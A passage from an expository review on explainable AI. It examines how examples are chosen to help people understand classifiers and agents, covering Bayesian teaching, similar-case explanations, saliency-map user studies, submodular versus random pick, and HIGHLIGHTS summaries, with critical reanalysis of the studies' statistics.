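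They then tested I-CEE on photographs of everyday objects, birds and traffic signs, with a simulated user who could distinguish only two of four similar classes. I-CEE clearly beat Bayesian teaching on traffic signs and did best on birds once the user had seen at least 24 images. It also beat Bayesian teaching on everyday objects, but lost to two methods from *active learning*, the study of how to choose which items people should label to train a model. Rong and colleagues suspect that the saliency maps were too vague on these small, blurry pictures. The simulations favour I-CEE because the simulated users follow the same equations that I-CEE uses to model them.

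The user study had 100 participants. Half saw examples chosen by I-CEE, and half saw examples chosen by Bayesian teaching. Everyone saw 20 explained images and then answered 15 questions about which label the classifier would give. On traffic signs, the I-CEE group predicted better by 11.5%, a statistically significant difference. On birds, the groups did not differ significantly overall. Rong and colleagues point to the six bird questions on which the classifier was wrong, where the I-CEE group scored 46.3% and the other group 40.3%. This difference is about a third of a question per person, and they report no significance test for it.

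The experiment did not test whether tailoring examples to each person helps. Rong and colleagues first had participants study the images as if there were only two classes, so that everyone would think like the simulated user, and then showed the whole I-CEE group examples chosen for that user. They did not estimate what each participant knew. A direct test would estimate each person's weights and give half of the participants examples chosen for somebody else, as in the simulation with the cubes and cylinders.

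The result on traffic signs may also have a simpler explanation. According to Rong and colleagues, Bayesian teaching picked examples that showed the important features of only two of the four classes. Any method that covered all four might have done as well as I-CEE, without a model of the user. The study had no group that saw random examples, which could have settled this.

### When the learner model is wrong

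A wrong learner model can lead the teacher to pick an example that strengthens a user's mistaken belief. If the teacher assumes Ben is like Ann, it picks the light-coated husky. Ben's belief in snow rises only from 0.20 to 0.22, while his mistaken belief in coat colour rises from 0.70 to 0.77, because he already expected a light coat to go with the output "wolf".

*Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) accepts that an inaccurate learner model leads to unreliable and confusing explanations, but argues that every explanation method assumes a learner model, whether or not its designers say so. This seems right for the methods in earlier sections. Submodular pick, for instance, is optimal for a user who fully understands a feature after seeing it once and never forgets it. Bayesian teaching at least makes its learner model explicit, so researchers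 can test it.

Tests so far have had mixed results. In the 2021 study with ResNet-50, the modelled learner's probability predicted how well people did on questions the AI got right, but not on those it got wrong. Yang, Folke and Shafto concede in their 2022 paper that this learner model correlated only weakly with human answers, and they built a better one for saliency maps. The new model starts from what people expect without an explanation, then compares the AI's map with the regions that other people had marked as important for each label. If the map resembles the regions marked for "toaster", the model gives "toaster" a higher probability.

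The new model's predictions closely matched the answers of 46 people who saw the maps, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and were more accurate than predictions from people's prior expectations alone. The model also predicted that some explanations would make people worse at predicting the AI, which happened with the maps for 33 of the 89 images. But the model describes how people read a map, not how they learn from a set of examples. It also requires people to mark regions on every image, which would be a lot of work for a large collection.

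Robotics researchers have modeled what people learn from whole demonstrations. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught people how a simulated taxi weighs penalties against rewards, using a program that keeps many guesses about what the learner might believe and updates them after every demonstration. For example, if the taxi takes two extra steps to avoid mud, the penalty for crossing the mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps, so the program gives less weight to guesses with a smaller mud penalty. A journey with no mud nearby would not show how large that penalty is. Narayan used the program to prepare one fixed series of demonstrations aimed at common misconceptions.

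Participants who reasoned as the program assumed, by working out the costs and rewards behind the taxi's moves, predicted its behaviour best. This fits the idea that teaching works better when the program's model of the learner is right. But these people may simply have reasoned well, and would have done best with any demonstrations. Narayan also found that people remembered the robot's behaviour better if they had seen incorrect demonstrations and explained their own reasoning aloud.

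The user can also be wrong about how the teacher chooses examples. Some machine learners assume that a teacher selected their examples deliberately, which lets them draw stronger conclusions. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) notes that this advantage can disappear if the teacher doesn't behave as the learner assumes. People could be misled in a similar way, for instance if Ann mistakes a deliberately chosen exception for a typical case.

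A teacher who knows nothing about the user may do better to choose a varied, representative set of examples. Human teachers seem to do roughly this when they explain a category. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) compares several strategies with the choices of adults who picked one to three examples to teach a learner. The strategy that best matched their choices was making the set as a whole representative, with or without an added preference for variety. Choosing only the most typical items, or only the most varied ones, matched less well.

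### Knowing what to teach

Bayesian teaching also requires a target. If a developer already knows that the classifier relies on snow, telling the user so in one sentence is quicker than showing ten photographs. Examples are more useful when the target is hard to put into words. Narayan cites earlier work in which people found a robot's numerical costs and rewards overwhelming, which is one reason to teach with demonstrations.

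The target can also be information that only the computer has, such as the model's internal numbers or its answers on a large set of inputs, so nobody has to discover the fault in advance. But the learner model then has to predict how a person would generalise from a few examples to all those answers, and the evidence for such predictions is weakest on the AI's mistakes.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examined how hard it is to find errors in language models that examples could teach. They grouped test questions by topic and looked for topics on which a model got at least a third of the questions wrong. In a set of school mathematics problems sorted by the skill they require, GPT-3.5 had five such topics, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. The remaining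 errors are harder to teach because they were spread over topics on which the models usually did well.

They then checked how well automatic methods could describe the known weak topics, on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). A simple prompt to a language model often scored close to 4. A method that groups similar questions never scored above 3.25. Researchers had used this method in an earlier, unsuccessful attempt to teach users, and Stringham and colleagues think that poor descriptions may explain that failure.

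Even imperfect descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses helped people anticipate its failures. Twenty participants, mostly doctoral students and their friends, decided whether they would rely on the model for each of 20 questions. They then studied descriptions from the earlier attempt and decided again for the same questions. Eighteen improved, but there was no control group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice.

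The lessons also lowered accuracy in four subjects, including from 50% to 8% for questions on machine learning and from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. Participants apparently applied the descriptions to questions they did not fit. Everyone received the same lesson, whatever they believed beforehand. A teacher with a good learner model might have noticed the misunderstanding and added an example to correct it, but nobody has yet shown this with real users of a language model.

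## Choosing examples similar to the case in question

Someone judging a single case may not need to understand the whole model. A radiologist looking at an X-ray, for example, wants to know whether the model is right about that X-ray. On this view, people learn most from cases similar to the one they are judging, shown with the model's output on each.

Explaining an output by pointing to similar cases is an older idea than LIME. Doctors and lawyers have long reasoned from earlier cases, and the survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) cites evaluations of case-based explanation from 2003 and 2006, the later one for a system that supported the treatment of bronchiolitis, a lung infection in small children. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the simplest version, in which a program finds the training case nearest to the new one and gives its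 label as the justification, for instance that an applicant is a bad risk because a very similar applicant failed to repay. If the model itself classifies by nearest neighbours, this is how it reached its output. Any other model may have reached the same output in a different way, so the neighbour may not reflect its reasoning.

*Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* also points out that users are unlikely to accept one case as an explanation of another if they can't see why the two count as similar. Similarity measures also often have no fixed scale, so users can't tell whether the nearest case is close enough.

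Choosing examples by similarity can also take more of the user's time, because a similarity search picks new examples for every case, while SP-LIME picks them once for the whole model. A user who judges 14 cases with 12 examples each has up to 168 images to look at.

### What users say about similar cases

In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people from the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of AI. Participants imagined four situations: pricing a house, checking their own risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and preparing for a biology exam with a program that recognises birds. They looked at cards showing twelve forms of explanation, including similar examples, and picked and ranked those that would help them.

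Participants understood similar examples at once. One reported not having to think about them first, and another said that people make decisions in the same way. Participants wanted similar examples mainly to check the AI's answer and decide how far to trust it. The examples could also show how far off an unexpected answer was. One participant reasoned that if the user's own answer appeared among the similar cases, the AI might only need some improvement.

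Some of the trust was emotional. A 33-year-old participant thought diabetes unlikely at that age, then imagined reading about a similar person who had developed it, and said the example "kind of got me in the gut". This reaction is only partly a reason to use similar examples, because one case is little evidence of the risk, and the story would be just as moving if the AI were wrong.

Some participants did not want to read other people's medical records, and asked for a table that lined up the cases' features and highlighted the important ones. Others were confused when the similar cases had different predictions, because they could not tell which one applied to their own case. Jin and colleagues suggest that typical examples of each class may avoid this, because they are easier to tell apart. However, most participants mistook the typical examples for similar ones, and only a few realised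 that they showed an average. For the self-driving car, some people wanted to see unusual conditions, such as driving at night or a dog jumping into the road, which similar scenes of ordinary traffic would not show.

The cards were mock-ups with invented content, and nobody had to forecast what an AI would do, so the interviews only show what people like and find easy to read. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings did not predict their forecasts, which is a reason not to infer more from the interviews.

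### Twelve photographs for every question

Alqaraawi and colleagues did ask people to forecast. They tested saliency maps, using similar examples as the test material. They took VGG16, a well-known image network, and trained it further on PASCAL VOC, the photograph collection with the tagged horses. For each of 20 kinds of object, the network gives a photograph a score between 0 and 1, and it reports the object if the score is above a threshold for that kind. The researchers did not train it to the highest possible accuracy, because they wanted to study how people learn a model's limitations as well as its strengths.

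The 64 participants had a technical background and took part online. They all saw the same 14 photographs from outside the training data, seven for cats and seven for horses, and had to say whether the network would recognise a cat or a horse in each. They also rated their confidence and listed features they thought the network was sensitive to or ignored. They received £8, plus 50 pence for every correct forecast.

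Above each of these task photographs were 12 training photographs with the network's results. The researchers chose them as follows.

1. Run the task photograph through the network and record the activity in its last hidden layer, the one before the output. This gives a row of numbers, called an *embedding*.
2. Do the same for the training photographs and compute the cosine distance between the rows,

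$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

3. Use this distance to select six *true positives* (the network correctly reported the animal), three *false negatives* (it missed the animal) and three *false positives* (it reported an animal that was not there).

The cosine distance compares the proportions of the numbers and ignores their size. The rows (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a distance of 0, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a distance of 0.04. Two photographs are therefore close if the network represents them similarly. Such photographs usually, but not always, look alike to a person.

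Alqaraawi and colleagues hoped that people would work out why the network succeeded or failed by comparing similar examples it had got right and wrong. This mix of successes and failures confused some of the people Jin and colleagues interviewed. Alqaraawi and colleagues also cite an earlier study of a sketch-recognition program, in which ordinary examples of the intended object improved people's understanding. Comparisons with other objects did not always improve their opinion of the program, possibly because the comparisons exposed its limitations.

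The researchers based the number of examples and most of their other choices on pilot studies. True positives made up half of the examples because their saliency maps had been the most informative. The researchers used only cats and horses because pilot participants got confused when the animal or object in question kept changing, and learned little about any one of them. They chose task photographs with middling scores because people could hardly predict the network's output when the score was near the threshold and found it easy when the score was high. They made the maps with LRP because most pilot participants preferred its contours to LIME's patches.

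Because the number of examples of each type was fixed, the network had reported the animal in nine of the 12 examples for every question, so the count gave no hint of the answer. If the program had shown the 12 nearest photographs instead, participants could have guessed that the network did whatever it had done in most of them. The fixed numbers also meant that the program had to find three errors of each type for every question, even if the nearest ones were not very similar to the task photograph.

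Participants were divided into four groups of 16. Two groups saw a saliency map beside each example, and two did not. Within each pair, one group saw a bar chart of the network's ten highest scores for each example. Nobody saw a map or chart for the task photograph.

### How well people forecast the network

People with saliency maps forecast 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them, a difference of about 0.8 questions out of 14. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and one fewer correct forecast in the groups with maps would probably have raised p above the usual threshold of 0.05. The maps account for about 6% of the variation between participants (eta squared = 0.063). The bar charts made no significant difference, alone or combined with the maps. Confidence was about the same in all four groups, with a typical answer of "slightly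 confident".

Forecasts were much better when the network was right than when it was wrong.

| Task photographs | Number | Correct forecast | Correct, all participants | Figure in the paper's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 6 | "Yes" | 79.4% | – |
| False positives | 4 | "Yes" | 46.9% | 49.2% |
| False negatives | 4 | "No" | 36.7% | 43.8% |

Alqaraawi and colleagues do not explain why the last two columns differ. The percentages in the first of these columns fit the whole study, because they give 519 correct forecasts out of 896, the same total as the results with and without maps. Those in the second are too high for that, but would fit if they covered only the 32 people who saw maps. In that case, the maps made almost no difference on true positives (about 80% against 79%) and a small one on false positives (49% against 45%), and most of their benefit would have come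 from false negatives (44% against 30%). The paper does not confirm this reconstruction, which is based on the printed percentages. The researchers warn that their design does not support conclusions about separate outcomes, partly because they did not fully balance the order of the tasks.

They describe forecasts of the errors as worse than chance. This is fair for the false negatives, but 46.9% or 49.2% is close to chance. Participants said "yes" to 79% of the animals that the network found and 63% of those that it missed, so they had some idea of which ones it would miss. They may have learned this from the examples, or just guessed that a dark or blurred photograph would be harder for the network. They were not simply reporting whether they could see an animal themselves, since they would then have been right on all the true positives and wrong on all the errors.

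Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate such systems on difficult cases. That is plausible, but the researchers fixed the 42.9% themselves when they chose 14 photographs, six of which the network got right, and participants had no way of knowing this. The same expectation would have been about right for a network that was correct two times in three, and too low for a better one. Hase and Bansal had set the share of correct cases at half.

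The choice of tasks also makes the headline result harder to interpret. The tasks included no *true negatives*, which are photographs without the animal in which the network correctly reported none. As a result, "yes" was the right answer for ten of the 14 photographs, and someone who always said "yes" would have scored 71.4%, more than either group. The comparison between the groups is still fair because everybody answered the same questions, but the 60.7% score should not be judged against a 50% baseline for guessing.

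### What the maps drew attention to

The maps had a much larger effect on what people said about the network. Two researchers sorted the features participants named into those a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline, and general attributes, such as colour, background or image quality. Features a map could highlight made up 83.9% of those named by people with maps and 54.6% of those named by people without. This time the maps accounted for about 30% of the variation. For horses, people with maps named legs, tail, belly and outline much more often, and colour and background less often.

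These figures exclude two participants who misunderstood the task. The researchers also dropped the question about features the network ignores, because many people misread it.

Nobody checked whether the features people named were the ones the network relied on. If the network missed some horses because the photographs were dark, a person who had learned to look for legs would have been paying attention to the wrong thing. Alqaraawi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and add that people without maps may make the opposite mistake, blaming the lighting when it is not a major cause of failure.

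### The same examples for everyone

This study compared examples with maps to the same examples without them, so it shows how much the maps added when the examples were similar to the task photograph. It cannot show whether similar examples are better than random, typical or unusual ones, because no group saw any of those. One of Alqaraawi and colleagues' two main conclusions is that researchers still need to find out how the choice of examples affects people's understanding of a system.

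Alqaraawi's doctoral thesis, *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications* (2022), comes closer to a comparison but never makes one directly. It describes two earlier studies with the same type of network and the same photograph collection. In the first, 20 people could browse a large set of training photographs and choose which to look at. They predicted ten outputs and got 67% right with maps and 65% without.

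Participants' browsing habits varied widely. Some ignored the false negatives because they thought them irrelevant, while others ignored the false positives. Those who found a photograph almost identical to the one in the task had an advantage. Others found nearly identical photographs with different results and decided the exercise was guesswork. Alqaraawi concluded that he had to keep the examples fixed in later studies, because differences in what people looked at would otherwise hide the effect of the maps.

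In the second study, 64 people each answered 12 questions about horses, cats, cars and buses. Each question came with 12 example photographs whose network scores were close to the task photograph's, whether or not they looked like it. Maps made no significant difference to the forecasts. In the thesis, "sampling strategy" refers to whether the task photographs had high or medium scores, not to how the examples were chosen. People got 9.15 questions right when the scores were high and 6.47 when they were medium. The examples changed along with the task photographs, so the study cannot separate their effects.

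Alqaraawi then suggests that choosing examples with similar embeddings seems to improve people's forecasts. The evidence is a comparison between the 2020 study and the one before it, which also differ in several other ways. Participants in the earlier study got 53.9% right on photographs with medium scores, and those in the 2020 study got 57.9% right on average. But people forecast best when the network is right, and it was right on 43% of the task photographs in 2020, compared with only a third in the earlier study. If the 2020 participants had faced the earlier mix of outcomes and done as well on each kind, they would have scored 54.3%, so the mix alone could explain the improvement.

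Maps helped significantly only in the later study, perhaps because it used similar examples. But its participants also dealt with two kinds of object instead of four, and had to list the network's features for every photograph, a task Alqaraawi had added to make them think about features. Either change could have led them to use the maps more.

A direct test would keep the questions the same and change only the examples. Rong and colleagues did this with simulated users. They ranked the training images with each selection method and retrained a simulated user on the top-ranked images, labelled with the classifier's outputs. They then counted how often the simulated user gave the same label as the classifier on test images. Repeating this with more or fewer images shows how quickly simulated users learn from each method's selections. This experiment and their study with people answer part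 of the call for research on selection, but the methods compared in the study with people did not choose new examples to match each question.

### Are explanations of single cases enough?

The other main conclusion of Alqaraawi and colleagues is broader. They argue, for several reasons, that explanations of single cases alone cannot give people a solid understanding of how such a network classifies images, even if the examples are very informative.

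- A saliency map cannot show what is absent. If the network misses a horse because its legs are hidden, there is nothing to highlight, and the maps for false negatives were in fact nearly blank.
- Contrast and lighting belong to the whole photograph, so a map has no particular pixels to mark for them.
- The importance of a feature does not carry over to new photographs. A map does not tell the user whether the score would fall by 0.1 or by 0.6 if the tail were missing. In the next photograph the tail will have a different size and angle, and its effect may depend on what else is visible.

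They propose adding explanations that cover the whole model. One method they cite measures how strongly a general concept affects an output, such as how much stripes matter for "zebra". No group in their study received this kind of explanation, so the study does not show that people would have done better with one.

The point about absent features is weaker when the user sees several maps. In the second study of the thesis, the maps on the example photographs highlighted legs, and one task photograph showed a horse whose legs were hidden. Twelve of the 16 people in the group with maps correctly forecast that the network would miss this horse and gave the hidden legs as the reason. Four people without maps expected the network to recognise it because they could see its face. So people can notice that something is missing by comparing the new case with examples in which it was present. Alqaraawi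 chose this photograph afterwards because the groups differed on it, and the maps did not significantly help across all the photographs. The result still fits the reconstruction above, in which the maps of 2020 helped most with false negatives.

People can also see things that the network does not detect. Another participant expected the network to recognise a bus by its wheels, but the wheels hardly stood out from a black background, and the network missed the bus. People fill in the wheels because they know what a bus looks like. Alqaraawi suspects that, instead of judging whether the network will recognise an object, people often answer the easier question of whether they recognise it themselves. This resembles the belief projection that Yang and colleagues describe, and showing more examples of buses with wheels might even encourage it.

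Another study in the thesis, also relevant to the importance of features, placed the saliency map beside the task image itself, so participants did not have to generalise from other photographs. Each of the 144 participants saw one of six types of map, one of which came from a simple edge detector that traces outlines without using the network. For each of six images, participants guessed the network's score on a five-step scale, first without a map and then with one. They were right 17% of the time without a map and 30% with one, while random guessing would give 20%. The group with the edge detector also improved significantly, so some of the gain may have come from looking a second time. Alqaraawi offers another explanation, that outlines draw attention to features that networks often use.

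Participants then had to say which part of the animal, if covered, would lower the score most. Four of the five types of map that depend on the network, including LRP, did no better than the edge detector. So these maps did not convey how important a part was, even within the image they explained. This is a more basic problem than the one Alqaraawi and colleagues had described.

The fifth type, *semantic occlusion*, did better. A program covers one part of the animal at a time and measures the change in the score. If the score drops from 0.9 to 0.4 when the program covers the legs, it colours them according to the difference of 0.5. This method also explains a single case, so such explanations can show how important each part is, and the problem is with the other maps. Its success is not surprising, since it measures almost exactly what participants were asked about. It also requires people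 to outline the parts of each animal by hand, and it leaves out anything beyond the animal, such as the grass around a horse.

These experiments barely test the point about contrast and lighting, so the broad conclusion of 2020 rests mainly on people's low accuracy with one network, one type of map, two kinds of animal and one way of choosing examples. The low accuracy also depends on the questions. The researchers chose photographs to which the network gave middling scores, to leave room for differences between the groups, and the earlier study had found that people predicted 76% of the outputs correctly when the network's scores were high.

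*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) let participants edit texts during training and see how a text classifier's output and explanation changed. Participants could create examples close to any case that interested them, so the findings do not depend on a single choice of examples. Afterwards, they predicted the model's outputs on new texts only slightly better than chance, and the study found no evidence that explanations helped.

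This was also true for a linear model, where a word's importance carries over because its weight is the same in every text, so the third reason that Alqaraawi and colleagues give cannot explain that failure. People may instead have been unable to remember enough of the weights, or to add them up for a new text. They would have the same difficulty if the whole model were explained with a long list of weights.

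## Do chosen examples help people more than random ones?

Random picking is the obvious baseline for a selection method. It takes almost no computation, and its examples are representative on average, so a method that takes as much computation as SP-LIME should give users something that a few random examples don't. Of the studies with people described so far, only the pilot by Kim and colleagues compared chosen examples with truly random ones, and it had four participants.

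### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues first compared chosen and random examples using a simulated user, which had to find the better of two classifiers that rate book or DVD reviews as positive or negative. They set up the task so that accuracy on held-out data did not show which classifier was better.

1. Add ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appears in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so it looks like a weak clue. In the test data it appears in 10% of both, so it is useless.
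2. Train pairs of random forests with 30 trees each, until two of them are within 0.1% of each other on the validation data but differ by at least 5% on the test data.
3. Show the simulated user $B$ explained reviews from the validation data. The user marks every artificial word in these explanations as untrustworthy.
4. Count how many of each classifier's predictions depend on the marked words. The user chooses the classifier with fewer such predictions.

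Across 800 runs, submodular pick with LIME explanations found the better classifier more often than any other combination of selection method and explanation method. Its advantage over random pick was largest when the user saw only a few examples.

The lead shrinks because a random sample soon includes most of the artificial words. If the two classes are equally large, each word appears in 15% of the reviews, so the probability that a random sample includes a given word is 56% with five reviews, 80% with ten and 96% with twenty. Users see somewhat fewer of the words than this because an explanation may leave a word out, but after twenty reviews, careful selection can add little. Choosing well matters most when users see only a few reviews, which is all people can manage.

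This simulated user is also ideal for submodular pick, because it detects every artificial word the first time the word appears and keeps a record of it. A person may not notice an odd word that appears once among fifty others.

In the anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a user who applies each rule wherever its conditions hold. For the re-arrest model, ten rules chosen by submodular pick together covered about 50% of the test cases, while a single random rule covered 4.8% on average. These figures don't show how much submodular pick helped, because they compare ten rules with one. The paper shows the coverage of random sets only as a curve.

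The 4.8% figure implies that ten random rules would cover at most about 39% of cases on average, so submodular pick gained at least 11 percentage points. If a share $q$ of all the rules applies to a case, ten random rules all miss it with probability $(1-q)^{10}$. The average of $q$ over all cases is 4.8%, and ten rules cover the most when $q$ is the same for every case, which gives $1 - 0.952^{10} \approx 39\%$. The real gain was probably larger, because some cases are much easier to cover than others.

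In simulations, anchors covered more cases than LIME at the same precision with submodular pick, but neither clearly covered more with random picks. Like the comparison of ExplainReduce with random selection, these simulations show that the algorithms improve the scores they were designed to improve. The paper's study with 26 students compared LIME with anchors but didn't vary how the explanations were picked, so it can't show whether choosing anchors carefully helps people.

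### Choosing between two classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues then gave people a similar choice between the two newsgroup classifiers. The one trained without many of the suspect words is better, because it correctly classifies more web pages from outside the newsgroups. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each looked at six documents, with six-word explanations from both classifiers side by side, and said which classifier would do better in the real world.

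The experiment had four conditions, with 100 people in each. The documents came from either submodular or random pick, and the explanations from either LIME or a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the output changes. Madsen and colleagues quote the LIME results, in which 89% of people chose the better classifier with submodular pick, compared with 75% with random pick. People also did better with submodular pick when they saw the simpler method's explanations, though LIME beat that method under both kinds of pick.

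Ribeiro and colleagues report no significance test, but their figures are enough to calculate one. A standard two-proportion test gives $z = 2.58$ and $p \approx 0.01$, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3.5 to 24.5 percentage points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

The test treats the 100 people in each condition as the sample, but the experiment used only one pair of classifiers. Submodular pick returns the same documents whenever it runs on the same explanations, so everyone in the submodular pick condition probably saw the same six. The experiment is therefore good evidence that those six documents were better than random ones, but weaker evidence that submodular pick would find equally good documents for another model.

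Random pick did fairly well here because the fault was common. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training texts, so about 77% of random sets of six contain it at least once, and the other suspect words give people more chances to notice a problem. Most participants said they decided because one classifier clearly used more meaningful words. With a rarer fault, random pick would do worse, and submodular pick might too, since it favours common features.

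### Repairing a classifier

In the second experiment, Turk workers tried to repair the worse of the two classifiers. Each saw ten posts, with explanations of ten words each, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words. Ten people took part in the first round, which produced ten new classifiers. Five people worked on each of these in the second round, producing 50 classifiers, and five worked on each of those in the third, producing 250. The researchers measured the improvement on outside web pages that the participants never saw.

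Accuracy on those pages rose with both methods of picking examples, but it rose more with submodular pick. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three people could produce a much better classifier with just under 11 minutes of combined work.

People deleted an average of 200 words over the three rounds with submodular pick and 157 with random pick. Ten explanations of ten words each contain at most 100 different words, and fewer when words repeat. Randomly picked posts often repeat words like "Posting". Submodular pick avoids repeats, so its users had more distinct words to judge, which may explain some of the extra accuracy.

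This helps somebody who wants to clean up a classifier, because finding bad words is the whole task. But it doesn't mean people understood the classifier any better. A fairer test of understanding would give the random group extra posts until both groups had seen the same number of different words.

Participants agreed closely about what to delete. At least half of the users selected 174 of the 200 words, and all of them selected 68. Ribeiro and colleagues report these figures only for submodular pick, so the agreement may be due more to how obviously bad the words were than to the choice of posts. The 250 final classifiers also build on the work of the first ten people, so they provide much less evidence than 250 independent attempts would.

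Alqaraawi and colleagues criticise both experiments for having no significance tests and no comparison group that saw no explanations. The calculation above largely makes up for the missing test in the experiment on choosing between classifiers. The word counts and averages reported for the repair experiment don't allow a similar calculation, so its result remains less certain.

A group without explanations would show whether explanations help at all. Its absence matters less for comparing chosen examples with random ones, because the random group serves as the control, since both groups saw the same number and kind of explanations. But if random examples can do harm, chosen examples could beat them without helping users.

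### When random examples do harm

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *PROTOTEX*, built a classifier to detect propaganda in sentences from the news. It learns 20 prototypes, which are points in its internal representation rather than actual sentences, and calculates its output from the distances between the new sentence and these points. To explain an output, the program finds the five prototypes that influenced it most and shows the training sentence closest to each. The examples therefore change with every input, as they do when a program chooses similar cases.

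The study used 20 test sentences. The model labeled ten of them "propaganda" and ten "no propaganda", and five of the labels in each group were wrong. Participants knew that the model was wrong half the time. In one task, they judged for themselves whether a sentence was propaganda.

| What participants saw besides the sentence | Correct judgements of propaganda |
|---|---|
| No examples | 59% |
| Five examples chosen through the model's prototypes | Between the other two |
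| Five random training sentences | 44% |

People did better with chosen examples than with random ones, but better still with no examples at all, so a study with only the random group as a control would have made the chosen examples look successful. Das and colleagues found that the chosen examples improved people's judgements on sentences the model had classified correctly. On sentences it had misclassified, people's accuracy fell to 38%, below even the random group's.

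In the other task, participants saw five examples and then predicted the model's output, or could say they had no idea. They were right 50% of the time with the chosen examples and 43.3% with random ones. Random guessing among the five available answers would be right 40% of the time. The test had no group without examples.

Most of this small difference comes from people who declined to answer. With random examples, 23.3% of responses were "no idea", compared with 8% for the chosen ones. Of the forecasts people made, about 54% were right with chosen examples and 56% with random ones. The chosen examples seem to have made people more willing to guess, but not more accurate.

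The difference could also be due to chance. Das and colleagues collected 540 responses in total and don't report a significance test for this comparison. Even if all 540 had come from this one task, split evenly between the two conditions, the p-value would be about 0.12, and with fewer responses it would be higher.

The model's design may have made forecasting harder. Only one of the 20 prototypes represents sentences without propaganda, so at least four of the five examples came from propaganda prototypes, even when the model's output was "no propaganda". In those cases, the examples would have misled a participant who took them as typical of the output.

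### Tutorials on fake hotel reviews

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, compared submodular pick with random pick more directly and with more people. Their classifier separates genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones by people who imagined a stay. It is right 86.3% of the time, partly because fake reviewers tend to write "Chicago" where a real guest would name a particular place.

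The 480 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, had to tell genuine reviews from fake ones. Most first went through a tutorial, in some cases with ten example reviews. For each example they made a guess, then saw the right answer, the classifier's output and its ten most important words in colour. Lai and colleagues chose the ten examples in one of three ways:

- at random;
- by submodular pick, with the same formula as in SP-LIME;
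- by *spaced repetition*, a rule of their own that counts a word as covered only if it appears in two examples at least three places apart.

People remember things better when they see them again after a gap, which is the basis of spaced repetition. This finding contradicts the assumption behind feature coverage that a second example of the same word adds nothing.

Of the other three groups, one received written guidelines from earlier research, one received both the guidelines and spaced examples, and one received no tutorial. Each of the six groups had 80 people. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help. Lai and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance, including that both kinds of chosen examples would beat random ones and that spaced repetition would beat submodular pick.

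None of these predictions held. All the tutorials led to accuracies of around 60%, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Only the guidelines ($p = 0.0175$) and the random examples ($p = 0.007$) made a significant difference compared with no tutorial. The groups were equally large and the test used one estimate of error for all of them, so the smallest p-value belongs to the largest difference. The group with random examples must therefore have scored highest.

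The study could have missed a modest benefit. With the correction for comparing six groups, a gap between two groups had to be about five percentage points to count as significant, even if participants differed only by luck. But the results showed no sign of an advantage for chosen examples.

Noise in the explanations can't be the reason, because the classifier was linear and Lai and colleagues could read each word's importance directly from the classifier's weights instead of estimating it with LIME. A word also has the same weight in every review, which should suit submodular pick, because people need to see the word only once to learn which class it supports.

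A more likely reason is that people remember only a few words from the examples, so a set that covers more words helps them little. In an earlier interview study with 16 graduate students, 12 had seen examples chosen by one of the two algorithms. Seven of these 12 tried to remember individual words or match patterns, and all 12 were confused about why particular words counted as signs of a fake. One said they "can't seem to find a rhyme or reason" for them.

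Participants had to find the correct label for each review rather than predict the classifier's answer, so even someone who imitated the classifier perfectly would have got about 14% of the reviews wrong. The classifier also happened to be right on all ten tutorial examples, so they could not teach people where it fails.

In a second experiment, another 480 people all had the same tutorial, but some also saw the classifier's important words marked in the review they were judging, with one colour for genuine and another for fake. This raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%, a far larger gain than any choice of examples had produced.

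### Clips of a game-playing program

The best evidence that people benefit from chosen examples comes from studies of programs that act over time. Such a program, called an *agent*, may make thousands of decisions in one game, most of them routine. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) selects short video clips of the most important moments.

Their algorithm uses the agent's *Q-values*. $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's own estimate of the points it will collect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best and the worst action,

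$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

In an empty corridor, the agent's expected score might be 1,000 points if it goes left and 980 if it goes right, which gives an importance of 20. With a ghost directly to its right, the expected scores might be 900 and 100, which gives an importance of 800. The algorithm runs 50 games, keeps the five most important situations and shows each with the moves just before and after it.

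The five most important moments may be nearly identical. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. This leaves room for less important clips that show something different. Submodular pick avoids redundant explanations for much the same reason.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which ghosts chase the player. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a ten-cent bonus if they chose the better one. Every participant saw every kind of summary.

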